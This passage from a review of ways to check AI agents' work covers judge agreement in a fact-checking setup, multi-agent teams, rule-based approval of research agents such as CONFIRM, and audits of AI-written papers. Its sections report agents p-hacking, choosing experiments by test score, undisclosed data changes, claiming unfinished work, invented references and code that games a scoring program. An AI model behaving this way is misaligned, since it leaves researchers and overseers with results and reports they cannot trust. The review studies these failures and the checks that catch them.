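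As single judges, the larger Qwen model and Gemma had a κ of 0.78. Each was right on just over half of the claims, so independent judges would have been both right or both wrong on about 50% of them, but these two were on about 89%. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims. The two sizes of Qwen had a lower κ, 0.52, despite being from the same family.

Many of these errors occurred because both larger models tended to answer "not enough information". The larger Qwen model gave that answer on 151 claims and Gemma on 139, compared with 93 for the small Qwen model. One claim said that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The small model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while both larger models answered "not enough information". Every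 Tribunal with one of the larger models as auditor also abstained, whichever model had proposed the findings.

The auditor's model largely determined how hearings ended. Pairs of Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when their proposers differed. Pairs with the same proposers but different sizes of Qwen as auditor agreed on only 72% to 75%. The Tribunal was therefore much like a second judge that read one quotation at a time, and it could be only as independent as its auditor.

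Certificates helped most when the auditor behaved differently from the judge. They raised the larger Qwen judge's correct verdicts from 156 to 186 when the small Qwen model was the auditor and the larger one proposed the findings. But the small model also got 186 right as a single judge, in 46 seconds per claim, so the more complex setup mostly made up for choosing the wrong judge.

These results may not hold for stronger models or other instructions. The researchers developed the instructions with the small model, used compressed versions of all the models, and turned reasoning off. The instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models may simply have followed them more strictly. The researchers ran each arrangement only once, and differences of less than about five to eight points were generally too small to detect. Still, a designer who wants an independent auditor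 should compare the models' errors on the task at hand, because model family may be a poor guide to whether those errors differ.

### Dividing the work

Agents can also divide the work itself, with each doing one part and sending its result to another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work alone and another component joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has both a lead agent and direct exchanges between agents. The revised version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

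The effect of using a team depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams completed 63.1% of financial analysis tasks, compared with 34.9% for single agents. These tasks divide naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another looks for news. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, centralised teams scored 28.2% and single agents 56.8%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could see both at once.

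The gains and losses nearly cancelled out across the six benchmarks, with an average relative change of −0.3%. Dividing work among agents is different from separating approval. A lead agent that checks its workers' results may catch some errors, but if it also wrote their assignments, it may be checking its own plan.

Mixing models did not clearly help either. In a small test on web research, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model. Mixed decentralised teams gained 2 points, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger member. As in Song's experiment, adding a different model may help only because that model is better.

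### Two very different error factors

Kim, Gu and colleagues report two measures with similar names. The *task-level error factor* is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. If a single agent fails on 50% of tasks and a team fails on 55%, the factor is 1.1. The *trace-level error factor* is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in records of the agents' runs. It doesn't count failed tasks.

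The researchers report task-level factors of about 1.1 to 1.3 and trace-level factors of 4.4 to 17.2. The table lists the trace-level factors alongside ratios of failure rates calculated from the paper's average success rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
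| Decentralised team | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

These ratios are lower than the paper's range for most teams, perhaps because the researchers averaged over the benchmarks differently. With either calculation, the effect on failed tasks is far smaller than the trace-level factors suggest.

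The larger numbers aren't multiples of the single-agent failure rate, though they are easy to misread that way because the paper also describes them as showing how individual mistakes "cascade to the final output". Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%. Banu cites the 17.2 and 4.4 beside a theorem that the ratio of a team's failure probability to a single agent's can't exceed the number of agents. The main experiments had at most four agents, so 17.2 can't be that ratio.

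The trace-level factor is hard to interpret even as a measure of wasted work. Independent teams have the highest factor, although their agents send each other no messages and the paper records no coordination failures for them. In the researchers' regression, the factor had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.66). The table suggests that joining several agents' outputs without comparing them is a bad idea, but it doesn't show that a lead agent's check makes a team four times as reliable.

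### What equal cost requires

Kim, Gu and colleagues say they matched the average number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt, but their other figures suggest that computation was not fully matched. Centralised teams completed almost the same share of tasks as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens per attempt. If so, the teams' average result is worse than it looks, and extra computation may explain part of their success in financial analysis.

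*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the study describes no fixed token limit for each attempt. That paper's stricter method gives the whole team one token allowance, which also covers hidden reasoning, instructions to tools and messages between agents. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) adds that Kim, Gu and colleagues' predictive model doesn't separate the size of a task from the arrangement of agents, so it can't show how much each contributes.

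Tran and Kiela (2026) found in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a single agent matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same limit on reasoning tokens. They explain this with the data processing inequality from information theory. A message can't contain more information about the question than the material its sender had, and usually contains less. An agent that sees only the message therefore can't do better than an ideal reader of the original material. Real models aren't ideal readers, so teams may still help. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, the teams in this experiment became competitive only when the researchers heavily corrupted the text.

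Pavlíček and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) that didn't favour working alone. Debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than voting for the same running time, though the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. But every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model there did worse than one call to a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. In the Tribunal experiment the larger model was the worse judge, so a designer can't assume that either a larger model or an arrangement of several calls is the better use of money. The comparison needs to include a larger model as well as repeated calls to the original one.

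## Research agents whose plans and findings are approved by fixed rules

In the Tribunal, models read the evidence and ordinary code derived the verdict. Some designers of research agents now divide statistical work similarly. A model plans the study, a program computes the result, and fixed rules determine whether the agent may report it.

### What agents do when they choose the analysis

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four AI coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked them for a compelling finding. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 98% of the reports contained a statistically significant result, compared with the 5% expected from a single planned test. By the arithmetic of the earlier 20-test example, an agent would reach these rates by reporting the best of about 15 to 76 independent tests.

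Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run. This didn't solve the problem, because the set of tests they corrected for depended on what they had seen in the data.

A reviewer who reads only the final report will often miss this kind of selection. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models to the same data and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing results, and on the immigration question they did so even after the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99. A reviewing model found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%),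 and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they judged (78%).

The rules need to lock more than the question. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, presumably because the agents could still choose the sample, the adjustments and the model. The pass criteria need locking too. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a test in which two agents had to pick whichever defensible result best fitted a hypothesis. The estimates barely moved, but one agent became more willing to declare support, and in one run an agent stretched its threshold to accommodate a p-value of 0.10.

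### A plan the agent can't change

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, describe a system that locks all of these choices for studies of brain scans. One of their examples concerns the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The question is whether it is smaller in people with Alzheimer's dementia. A language model turns this question into a plan that a program can read:

- The plan compares hippocampal volume in people with dementia and in cognitively normal people, and predicts a smaller volume with dementia.
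- It adjusts for age, sex, head size, scan site and scanner.
- It uses one collection of scans, ADNI, for the first analysis and another, OASIS3, for the replication.
- It declares one comparison.
- It sets the pass criteria for five checks.

A program confirms that the plan has every required field. It then locks the plan and computes a *hash*, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. Other code reads the outcome data only after that, then fits the statistical models and records the results. The language model writes a prose summary from this record. Another program compares the numbers and labels in the summary with the record and discards any that differ.

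The model writes the plan and, after the plan is locked, the summary. It can propose further analyses if the claim fails, but it can't change the locked plan's outcome, adjustments, number of tests or replication criteria. It never writes a result or a verdict. The model is the producer, the analysis scripts are the executor, and the five checks are the approver.

The model still has a lot of influence through the plan. If it left age out of the adjustments, the difference could look larger than it is, because people with dementia are often older than the comparison group and the hippocampus shrinks with age. The check for confounds (outside influences that can create or exaggerate an effect) tests only four variables, and age isn't one of them. It would catch the omission only if the plan itself listed age as a required adjustment.

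### What a lock proves

A hash can show that a plan hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the plan came before the results. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, acknowledges that its own records have this limit. Each of its plan files says that the plan was locked before the results, but anyone who can write the file can also write that line, so it is not independent evidence of the order. The paper therefore calls the files frozen specifications and does not claim independently verifiable preregistration.

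The evidence that a plan was fixed before the analysis read the outcomes is stronger when CONFIRM runs the whole study, because its code controls when that reading happens. When CONFIRM audits another agent's work, it relies on a timestamp to show that the plan came first, which is weak evidence if the agent could have written the timestamp.

Even when the steps happen in the right order, the model may already know the results from its training. The problem is worse when researchers use a language model as the measuring instrument, for example to judge from food diaries whether people ate less, because they can run the model as often as they like before registering a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concludes that traditional preregistration can't protect such studies, and proposes registering the plan for a model that comes out later.

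### Five checks and a verdict

Each check is a rule in ordinary code. The table applies the default settings to the hippocampal claim.

| Check | What the code requires | What this means for the hippocampal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests | The result is significant after correction for every test counted | p must be at most 0.05 if there was only one test |
| Confounds | No site, scanner, magnet-strength or software difference between the groups is missing from the adjustments | Site and scanner are in the plan, but a difference in software version would fail it |
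| Power | The study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect | About 175 people per group, for a simple comparison |
| Stability | At least 60% of alternative analyses agree | 15 of 24 must agree |
| Replication | The effect has the same direction and p is below 0.05 in every replication dataset | The hippocampus must also be significantly smaller with dementia in OASIS3 |

The modest effect in the power check is a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The 24 alternative analyses are all the combinations of including or leaving out head size, including or leaving out site, three ways of treating extreme values, and two kinds of statistical model (2 × 2 × 3 × 2). An analysis that fails to run counts as a disagreement, so the agent can't improve its score by making analyses crash.

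Researchers choose one of three standards before they see results. *Screen* requires the checks for repeated tests and confounds, *Replicate* adds replication, and *Full* requires all five checks. If the hippocampal claim passes all five, the code labels it "confirmed". If it fails, the code withholds it and gives the reason as "fragile" if it failed on repeated tests, confounds or stability. Otherwise the reason is "underpowered" or "non-replicated", depending on which check it failed. The record includes the outcome of every check, so a reader can apply a stricter standard later.

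### Counting the tests

The correction for repeated tests uses the largest of three counts:

M = max(declared tests, tests in the agent's log, tests the code ran)

For a claim about a single measurement, the p-value must be at most 0.05/M, where M is the number of tests the agent ran according to its log, even if it declared fewer. For example, if an agent declares one test but its log shows that it looked at 12 brain regions before choosing the hippocampus, M is 12 and the p-value must be about 0.004 or less. A claim fails regardless of its p-value if nobody documented how the agent chose it, or if the agent used the full dataset to choose it.

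The count is accurate only if the log is complete. It doesn't include tests that other researchers ran on the same public data and that the model may have learned about. Using the largest count instead of the sum can also undercount slightly, for example if an agent logs 12 tests and the code then runs three different ones.

When a claim fails, the model may propose revised analyses, but the original claim remains withheld. Otherwise an agent could keep changing a failed claim until some version passed and leave no trace of the failures. The model gets up to three rounds with five proposals each. It can't change the question, predicted direction, datasets or thresholds, or remove an adjustment. Every hypothesis tested during the search adds to M. A claim with one declared test and 15 tested revisions needs a p-value of about 0.003 or lower. The code rechecks earlier passes against the final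 count.

One claim in the paper, that older people have larger ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), shows the whole process. CONFIRM withheld the claim because four versions of the measuring software had processed the scans, the version was associated with age, and the plan didn't adjust for it. The model then proposed three revisions, all of which added the software version. The code rejected one without running it because it also restricted the sample to people aged 65 or over, a subgroup the rules didn't allow. The other two passed every check and passed again on *holdout* data, which CONFIRM had kept out of the search. The original claim failed on the same data.

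Most revisions that passed on the search data failed when CONFIRM tested them on holdout data. Starting from 215 withheld claims, a model that was told which check had failed found 70 revisions that passed on the search data. Of those tested on holdout data, 17% passed, compared with 7% for a model told only that the claim had failed and 9% for one that criticised its own analysis. The detailed diagnosis helped, but a pass on the search data was still weak evidence for a revised claim.

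Of 65 claims that CONFIRM had confirmed at the first attempt, only 16 passed all five checks again on holdout data. Another 22 failed on power alone, because the holdout samples were small, and the remaining 27 failed for other reasons. A "confirmed" claim has therefore met the criteria on particular datasets, and there is a substantial chance that it won't meet them on the next ones.

### The benchmark

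Wei and colleagues also built NeuroClaimBench, a set of 489 claims with locked plans and data. They gave 150 of these claims, called *controls*, a known flaw so that the right decision is always to withhold them. In 42 controls, the groups come mostly from different scan sites. Another 42 report a result picked from many tests without correction, and 42 more use randomly shuffled diagnoses. In 21 the sample is too small, and in three the effect fails to replicate.

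Most of the other 339 claims have no reference answer. The main tests use 51 claims that the scientific literature supports and 19 that it doesn't. Two models judged the published evidence, a third arbitrated, and neuroimaging experts finalised the labels.

The researchers compared CONFIRM with four other ways of deciding what to report. The direct judge is one call to GPT-5.5. The panel, adapted from the NeuroClaw system, uses GPT-5.5 as a biostatistician, a clinical neuroscientist and a methodology expert, and accepts a claim only if all three do. The significance filter accepts any result with p below 0.05 in the predicted direction in both the first and the replication data. The evidence rule, adapted from the VERITAS system, is another fixed rule, based on effect size and power in the first dataset.

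Every method received the same evidence as CONFIRM, including how strongly each site and scanner variable was associated with the groups. The last two columns below cover the claims about single measurements, which all the methods could judge.

| Method | Flawed controls accepted (of 150) | Literature-supported claims accepted (of 31) | Literature-unsupported claims accepted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
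| Evidence rule | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| Direct judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| Significance filter | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Panel of three roles | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

The comparison methods accepted between 79% and 100% of the site-confounded controls, while CONFIRM accepted none. The two rule-based methods ignore confounds, so their failure is unsurprising. The model judges were given the relevant numbers but still accepted the claims. Requiring three roles to agree helped only a little, which fits the earlier evidence that several copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

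An accepted control may still be a true statement. If a study takes its dementia patients from one site and its healthy participants from another, it can't show that the hippocampus is smaller with dementia, because the scanners could have produced the difference, but the claim may still be true. A judge might accept it because it matches the existing literature, even though the study doesn't support it. Wei and colleagues did not tune the judges' prompts on the benchmark, so the judges might have done better with a direct instruction to compare site differences with the list of adjustments.

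### Controls that match the checks

Most types of control are defined by the same flaws that the checks look for. The site-confounded controls leave out a site difference, and the code fails any plan that does so. The underpowered controls have less than 80% power, which is the threshold of the power check. The nonreplicating controls don't meet the replication criterion. CONFIRM's perfect score on these controls shows that the code works as intended, but it doesn't measure how often CONFIRM would accept faults that nobody had listed.

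The site-confounded controls also account for nearly all of the difference between CONFIRM and the model judges. Based on the reported percentages, the direct judge accepted about two of the other 108 controls, the panel and the significance filter about one each, and CONFIRM's Screen standard about five. The overall gap therefore depends on how many site-confounded controls the benchmark contains. If 10 of the 150 controls had been site-confounded instead of 42, and acceptance rates within each group had stayed the same, the direct judge would have accepted about 8% of all controls instead of 29%.

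Removing the checks one at a time supports the same conclusion. Without the confound check, the Full standard accepts 24% of the controls, about as many as the panel does. Without replication, it accepts only 2% of the controls, but its acceptance rate for literature-unsupported claims rises by 26 percentage points. Removing the power check raises the acceptance rate for controls by one percentage point, and removing the stability check or the correction for repeated tests changes nothing.

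A check that makes no difference when removed may still be useful, because another check can catch the same errors. The stability check, for example, partly repeats the correction for repeated tests, because it counts an alternative analysis as agreeing only if that analysis meets the corrected threshold. Removing both would be more informative than removing one at a time. On this benchmark, though, two of the five checks accounted for nearly all of the checks' combined effect.

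The literature claims are a fairer test because the researchers did not build them to fail particular checks. CONFIRM had no measurable advantage on these claims. The Full standard accepted the same shares of supported and unsupported claims as the panel, and the simple significance filter did about as well. Full accepted 13% of the unsupported claims, but there were only 15 of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 40% and a real difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed. When claims about patterns across many brain regions were included, Full and the direct judge each accepted 41% of the supported claims. Full accepted 11% of the unsupported ones and the judge 21%, a difference of two claims out of 19.

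One stress test goes beyond checking that the rules run. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the diagnosis for every control and let it propose revisions for ten rounds. Of these revisions, 10,716 ran and none passed, so the feedback did not teach the model to get a flawed study approved. However, the model was trying to repair the studies and was not instructed to evade the checks.

A stronger benchmark would have people who had never seen the checks plant faults, such as a wrongly coded diagnosis or an adjustment that creates a false effect. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that passing the checks does not prove that a finding is biologically true.

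### What the strictest standard withholds

The Full standard withheld 30 of the 51 literature-supported claims (59%). Of these, 26 (87%) failed to replicate in the second dataset, and most also failed the correction for repeated tests or the stability check. Wei and colleagues think the data justify this caution, since the published effects don't hold in these datasets under a plan fixed in advance.

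There is a good case for that reading. Journals favour positive results, as the comparison with Registered Reports suggested, so some published effects are probably false or exaggerated. The supported claims also passed the replication check more often, at about 49% compared with 16% for the unsupported ones.

But replication is one of CONFIRM's own checks, so the 87% only shows which check the claims failed and is not independent evidence that CONFIRM was right. A real effect can also fail to reach p < 0.05 in a second dataset by chance. If all 51 effects were real, and a claim only had to be significant in two independent datasets with a 64% chance of success in each, CONFIRM would still withhold 59% of the claims on average.

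The power check doesn't rule this out. It tests whether a study could detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a value used because none of the benchmark claims had a reference effect size from the literature. Real differences in the brain may be much smaller. When the researchers set the reference effect to 0.1, most of the studies failed the power check and only 14% of the supported claims passed all five checks. If effects of that size are typical, many of the failed replications provide little evidence about whether the effect exists.

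Whether 59% is too much therefore depends on how a laboratory treats a withheld claim. If it takes "withheld" to mean "these datasets do not establish it", the caution is reasonable, and the attached reason helps the laboratory decide what to do next. If it discards the claim as false, it will probably throw away real findings.

In the comparison of single measurements, the less demanding Screen standard accepted 61% of supported claims but also 40% of unsupported ones. By the formula for released errors, Screen multiplies the odds that a claim is wrong by about 0.66, and Full by about 0.28. The difference comes mainly from Full's replication check. On the full literature set, removing that check would release four more supported claims and five more unsupported ones. The check is worth keeping unless missing a real finding is clearly worse than publishing a false one.

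### Adding the checks to an existing agent

A designer can also keep an existing agent and use CONFIRM to veto its findings. The researchers tested this with the NeuroClaw panel, releasing a claim only if both the panel and the Full standard accepted it. The share of flawed controls accepted fell from 23% to 0%, and every literature-supported claim that the panel had accepted was still released.

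The panel and CONFIRM accepted exactly the same supported claims, so requiring both approvals rejected no more good work than requiring one. This is encouraging, because a second required approval should in theory reject more, but there were only about 15 of these claims.

The veto works only if the agent fixed its plan before seeing results. All the benchmark claims had such a plan, but an agent that explores data freely usually does not. For such agents, Gunsilius and colleagues propose resetting the agent after it has chosen an analysis and rerunning it on random parts of the data. If it chooses the same analysis more often when the p-value is low, its choice depended on the results, and they adjust the reported p-value accordingly. In one application, an agent called GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result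 was significant.

In simulations, this correction reduced the high false-positive rates to nearly 5%. It requires many runs of the agent, and it doesn't work if a person changes the instructions after seeing interim results, because nobody can reset the person and repeat their decisions. Locking a plan takes less computation when the researchers already know what they want to test.

### Evidence from a sequence of tests

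CONFIRM decides on one analysis at a time. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, which lets an agent keep designing new tests of a hypothesis and accumulates the evidence from them. One agent proposes each test after seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data. A separate model judges whether the test is relevant, and a second agent runs it and reports a p-value.

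Fixed arithmetic then converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied across tests. In POPPER's worked example the conversion is

e = 0.5 / √p

The example concerns whether the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal. The first test gave p = 1, an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, an e-value of about 5.3, which raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third test produced no p-value. After a fourth test with p = 0.00047, the product was 30.78, above the threshold of 10.

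If the hypothesis is false and every p-value is valid, the expected value of the product is at most 1, so the product can reach 10 at most 10% of the time. This holds even if the agent designs each test based on earlier results and stops as soon as it succeeds. Huang and colleagues tested the method on shuffled data, where there was nothing to find, and it accepted 8% to 10% of hypotheses across three benchmarks. On real data, it accepted 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that were meant to be true.

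The guarantee holds only if each test follows from the main hypothesis, since otherwise the agent could gather strong evidence for something irrelevant. A model has to judge this, because it can't be calculated. When the researchers removed the model that checks relevance, the false acceptance rate rose from about 8% on both genetics benchmarks to 34% on one and 30% on the other. The rate reached 78% on one of these benchmarks when a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, ran the whole process. The agent that runs the tests also sees the data and chooses the statistical method, which CONFIRM's fixed scripts prevent.

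### Evidence that a run took place

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) addresses a simpler fault, in which an agent reports work it never completed. Before a task runs, an approval step requires the agent to name the files and measurements that will prove success. After the task, code looks for them in a database of recorded runs. The agent can report success only if the run finished and the files exist.

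Chen tested eight tasks, once each. An agent with neither step claimed success on all eight without verifiable evidence. Chen reports that the agent made false claims on two tasks with only the second step and on none with both steps, and concludes that both are necessary.

The case descriptions don't support that conclusion. In both supposed failures, the check after the run found that evidence was missing and blocked the claim. The paper defines a false claim as one that the system marks as verified, so neither case should count. The approval step was useful because it kept two badly specified tasks from running, but the later check was already enough to stop the false reports. EviBound also checks mainly that evidence exists, so a study whose results are confounded by site could pass if its records were complete.

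### An auditor before the experiment

The systems described so far leave the final decision to rules. AgentX, which improves the models that choose what users of an online platform see, adds a model's judgement before any experiment runs. According to *AgentX* (2026), the agent that writes proposals in the original version determines what later agents may implement, evaluate and launch.

The newer version, described in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), divides that job between an Assembler, which writes the proposal, and an Auditor, which reviews it in a separate context. A proposal goes ahead only if the Auditor approves it and automated checks confirm its sources and model versions. Approval covers only the exact text reviewed, so any later edit needs another review. A different agent then runs the experiment, and the platform's fixed code measures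 the result.

In two cases, the Auditor found faults that the automated checks had missed. In one, the Assembler proposed to repair a bias in a model's predictions but targeted the wrong prediction. The Auditor sent the draft back after comparing it with the earlier experiment's report and code. In the other, the Assembler proposed to combine parts of two earlier models, but the first model already had the part it wanted to add. The Auditor blocked that draft and also the second, which put the new part in the wrong place and lacked a suitable success criterion. The corrections took about 20 and 27 minutes.

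In CONFIRM's benchmark, a rule caught a fault that model judges had missed, but the reverse happened in these two cases. The rules missed the faults because the code each draft referred to was real, even though it had little to do with the draft's purpose. A rule can easily check that a reference exists, but checking that it answers the research question takes judgement.

The Auditor and the Assembler both run on the same model, GLM-5.2, so their errors may be correlated. Yang and colleagues chose the two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't provide a rate of missed faults. The production figures don't provide one either. Over ten days the system made 886 attempts at a proposal and delivered 262, but an attempt can also end because the Assembler lacks evidence or runs out of time. Of 636 completed experiments, 560 beat the standard model in use, though many started from versions that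 already beat it. Measuring the Auditor's contribution would require running experiments on a set of drafts whether or not the Auditor had approved them.

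## Audits of finished AI-written research

AgentX's Auditor reads a proposal before anyone runs the experiment, but often no independent checker looks at an agent's work until the paper is finished. How much a checker can find at that point depends on what else it can examine, mainly the code and the *logs*, which record each step the agent ran and its output.

### Faults that don't show in the paper

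Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers on their own, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. They looked for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, choosing metrics that make the results look better, and choosing which experiment to report after seeing the results.

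The evidence was strongest for the last of these, choosing experiments by their test scores. Machine learning researchers usually train a model on one part of the data, compare versions on a second part (the *validation set*) and use a third part (the *test set*) only once, for the final score. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments that ranked the same way on all three parts. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept its choice. Before the reversal, the AI Scientist-v2 picked the top experiment in 82% of trials and never picked the bottom one. Afterwards, it picked the top one in 31.5% and the bottom one in 49%. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less. A reader of the resulting paper would see one experiment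 with a good test score and couldn't tell that the system had picked it for that score.

The systems also sometimes changed the data without disclosing it. In another experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, which limits a legitimate score to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 reported more than 97% in four of its 20 runs. It had used a subset of the data or made-up data, rather than training on the test data, and the finished papers didn't always mention this.

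Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect the four faults, using 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty. With only the paper, the model flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones. With the logs and code as well, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. By the formula for released errors, an approver with only the paper would multiply the odds that a released project is faulty by about 0.95, which barely lowers them. An approver that also had the logs and code would multiply the odds by about 0.31, but would refuse three in ten sound projects. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, so these rates may not hold for faults that agents produce themselves.

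Many auditors would have to work without execution records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### The four checks of the ScientistOne audit

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five research systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer engineering, such as sending data between clouds as cheaply as possible. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each problem came with an official scoring program. The audit has four checks:

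- *Score verification* runs the submitted code through the official scoring program and compares the result with the score in the paper. The two may differ by 1%, or by more if the program's own scores vary from run to run.
- *Specification violation* looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for instance by storing the answers to known test cases. Model judges read the code and the rules, and the majority decides.
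- *Reference verification* looks up every reference in scholarly databases. A model sorts out near misses, and a reference that matches no record counts as invented.
- *Method-code alignment* compares the paper's description of its method with the code. Model judges vote again. Leaving out details is acceptable, but describing a fundamentally different algorithm is not.

| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
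|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score check leaves out one of the five problems because its scores depend on the speed of the computer.

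A system could do well on one check and badly on another. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores reproduced, but a fifth of its references didn't exist. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the model's memory, while the two systems with no invented references took theirs from database records.

One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had added up an internal quantity and presented it as the official score. The paper defined its own metric, compared its method with a baseline on the same terms and drew reasonable conclusions, so a reviewer who checked only for internal consistency would have found nothing wrong. The drug-trial paper had the same weakness.

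AutoResearchClaw also shows that dividing the work can cause errors. It writes code in one phase and the paper in a later one, and the writing agent doesn't see how the submitted program works. The agent has to describe the method from information about the experiments, and it invents the rest. One of the system's papers reported a score within 3% of the re-run, but the code contained none of the three techniques the paper described. A writing agent needs to see the work it describes, even though an approver can do without the producer's reasons.

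The AI Scientist-v2 gave its writing model summaries of every stage of the experiments, and four of the seven papers that failed the score check reported a score from a different version of the code than the one submitted. In one case, the submitted version had scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39.

### Auditors with a system in the comparison

Meng and colleagues built both ScientistOne and the audit, and they designed the system around the kinds of claim that the audit checks. It takes references from a database, ties numbers to lines in the experiment log, and runs a Claim Verifier over the draft before releasing it. ScientistOne's audit results therefore show that it largely meets its designers' own standard, much as CONFIRM's perfect score on its controls showed that its rules worked as intended.

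The other four systems were at a disadvantage because their developers hadn't built them for these problems. The AI Scientist-v2 needed new instructions throughout, since it kept trying to train neural networks. Meng and colleagues blame this mismatch for most of its ten rule violations, and they advise against comparing it with the others on rule violations or method-code alignment. Some score checks also failed for reasons other than a false report. For example, five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed because the re-run lacked helper files they needed.

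The numbers are also small. ScientistOne's lead over AI-Researcher on method-code alignment, 14 papers to 12, could easily be chance. Its lead on reproduced scores, 12 to 5 for two of the other systems, is much harder to explain by chance.

The model judges missed at least two violations, one of them in ScientistOne's own code. One task is to arrange a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. The scoring program counts rows and characters but doesn't check that each value stays in its column, so code can raise its score by moving values between columns. Three systems submitted code that did this. Only AI-Researcher's was flagged by a majority of the judges. Two of five judges flagged DeepScientist's and one of five flagged ScientistOne's, so the results table lists zero violations for both systems. Score verification can't catch this trick because it relies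 on the same scoring program.

Meng and colleagues disclose these cases and say the true failure rates are probably higher than reported. People confirmed every failure that the first three checks flagged, but nobody searched systematically for failures the checks had missed. The reference check establishes only that a cited work exists, not that it supports the claim citing it.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

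Reproducing a paper's score doesn't show that the described method produced it. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to audit 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published AI models and reports what it did. They couldn't audit 92, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. In 28 of the other 96, they found at least one inconsistency between the report and the code.

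The most common inconsistency was code that differed substantially from the method in the report (10 repositories), followed by test data or answers leaking into the work (7). Only one repository had a result typed directly into the code, and none had an invented dataset. Re-running the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but eight of those had an inconsistency that this check alone would have missed.

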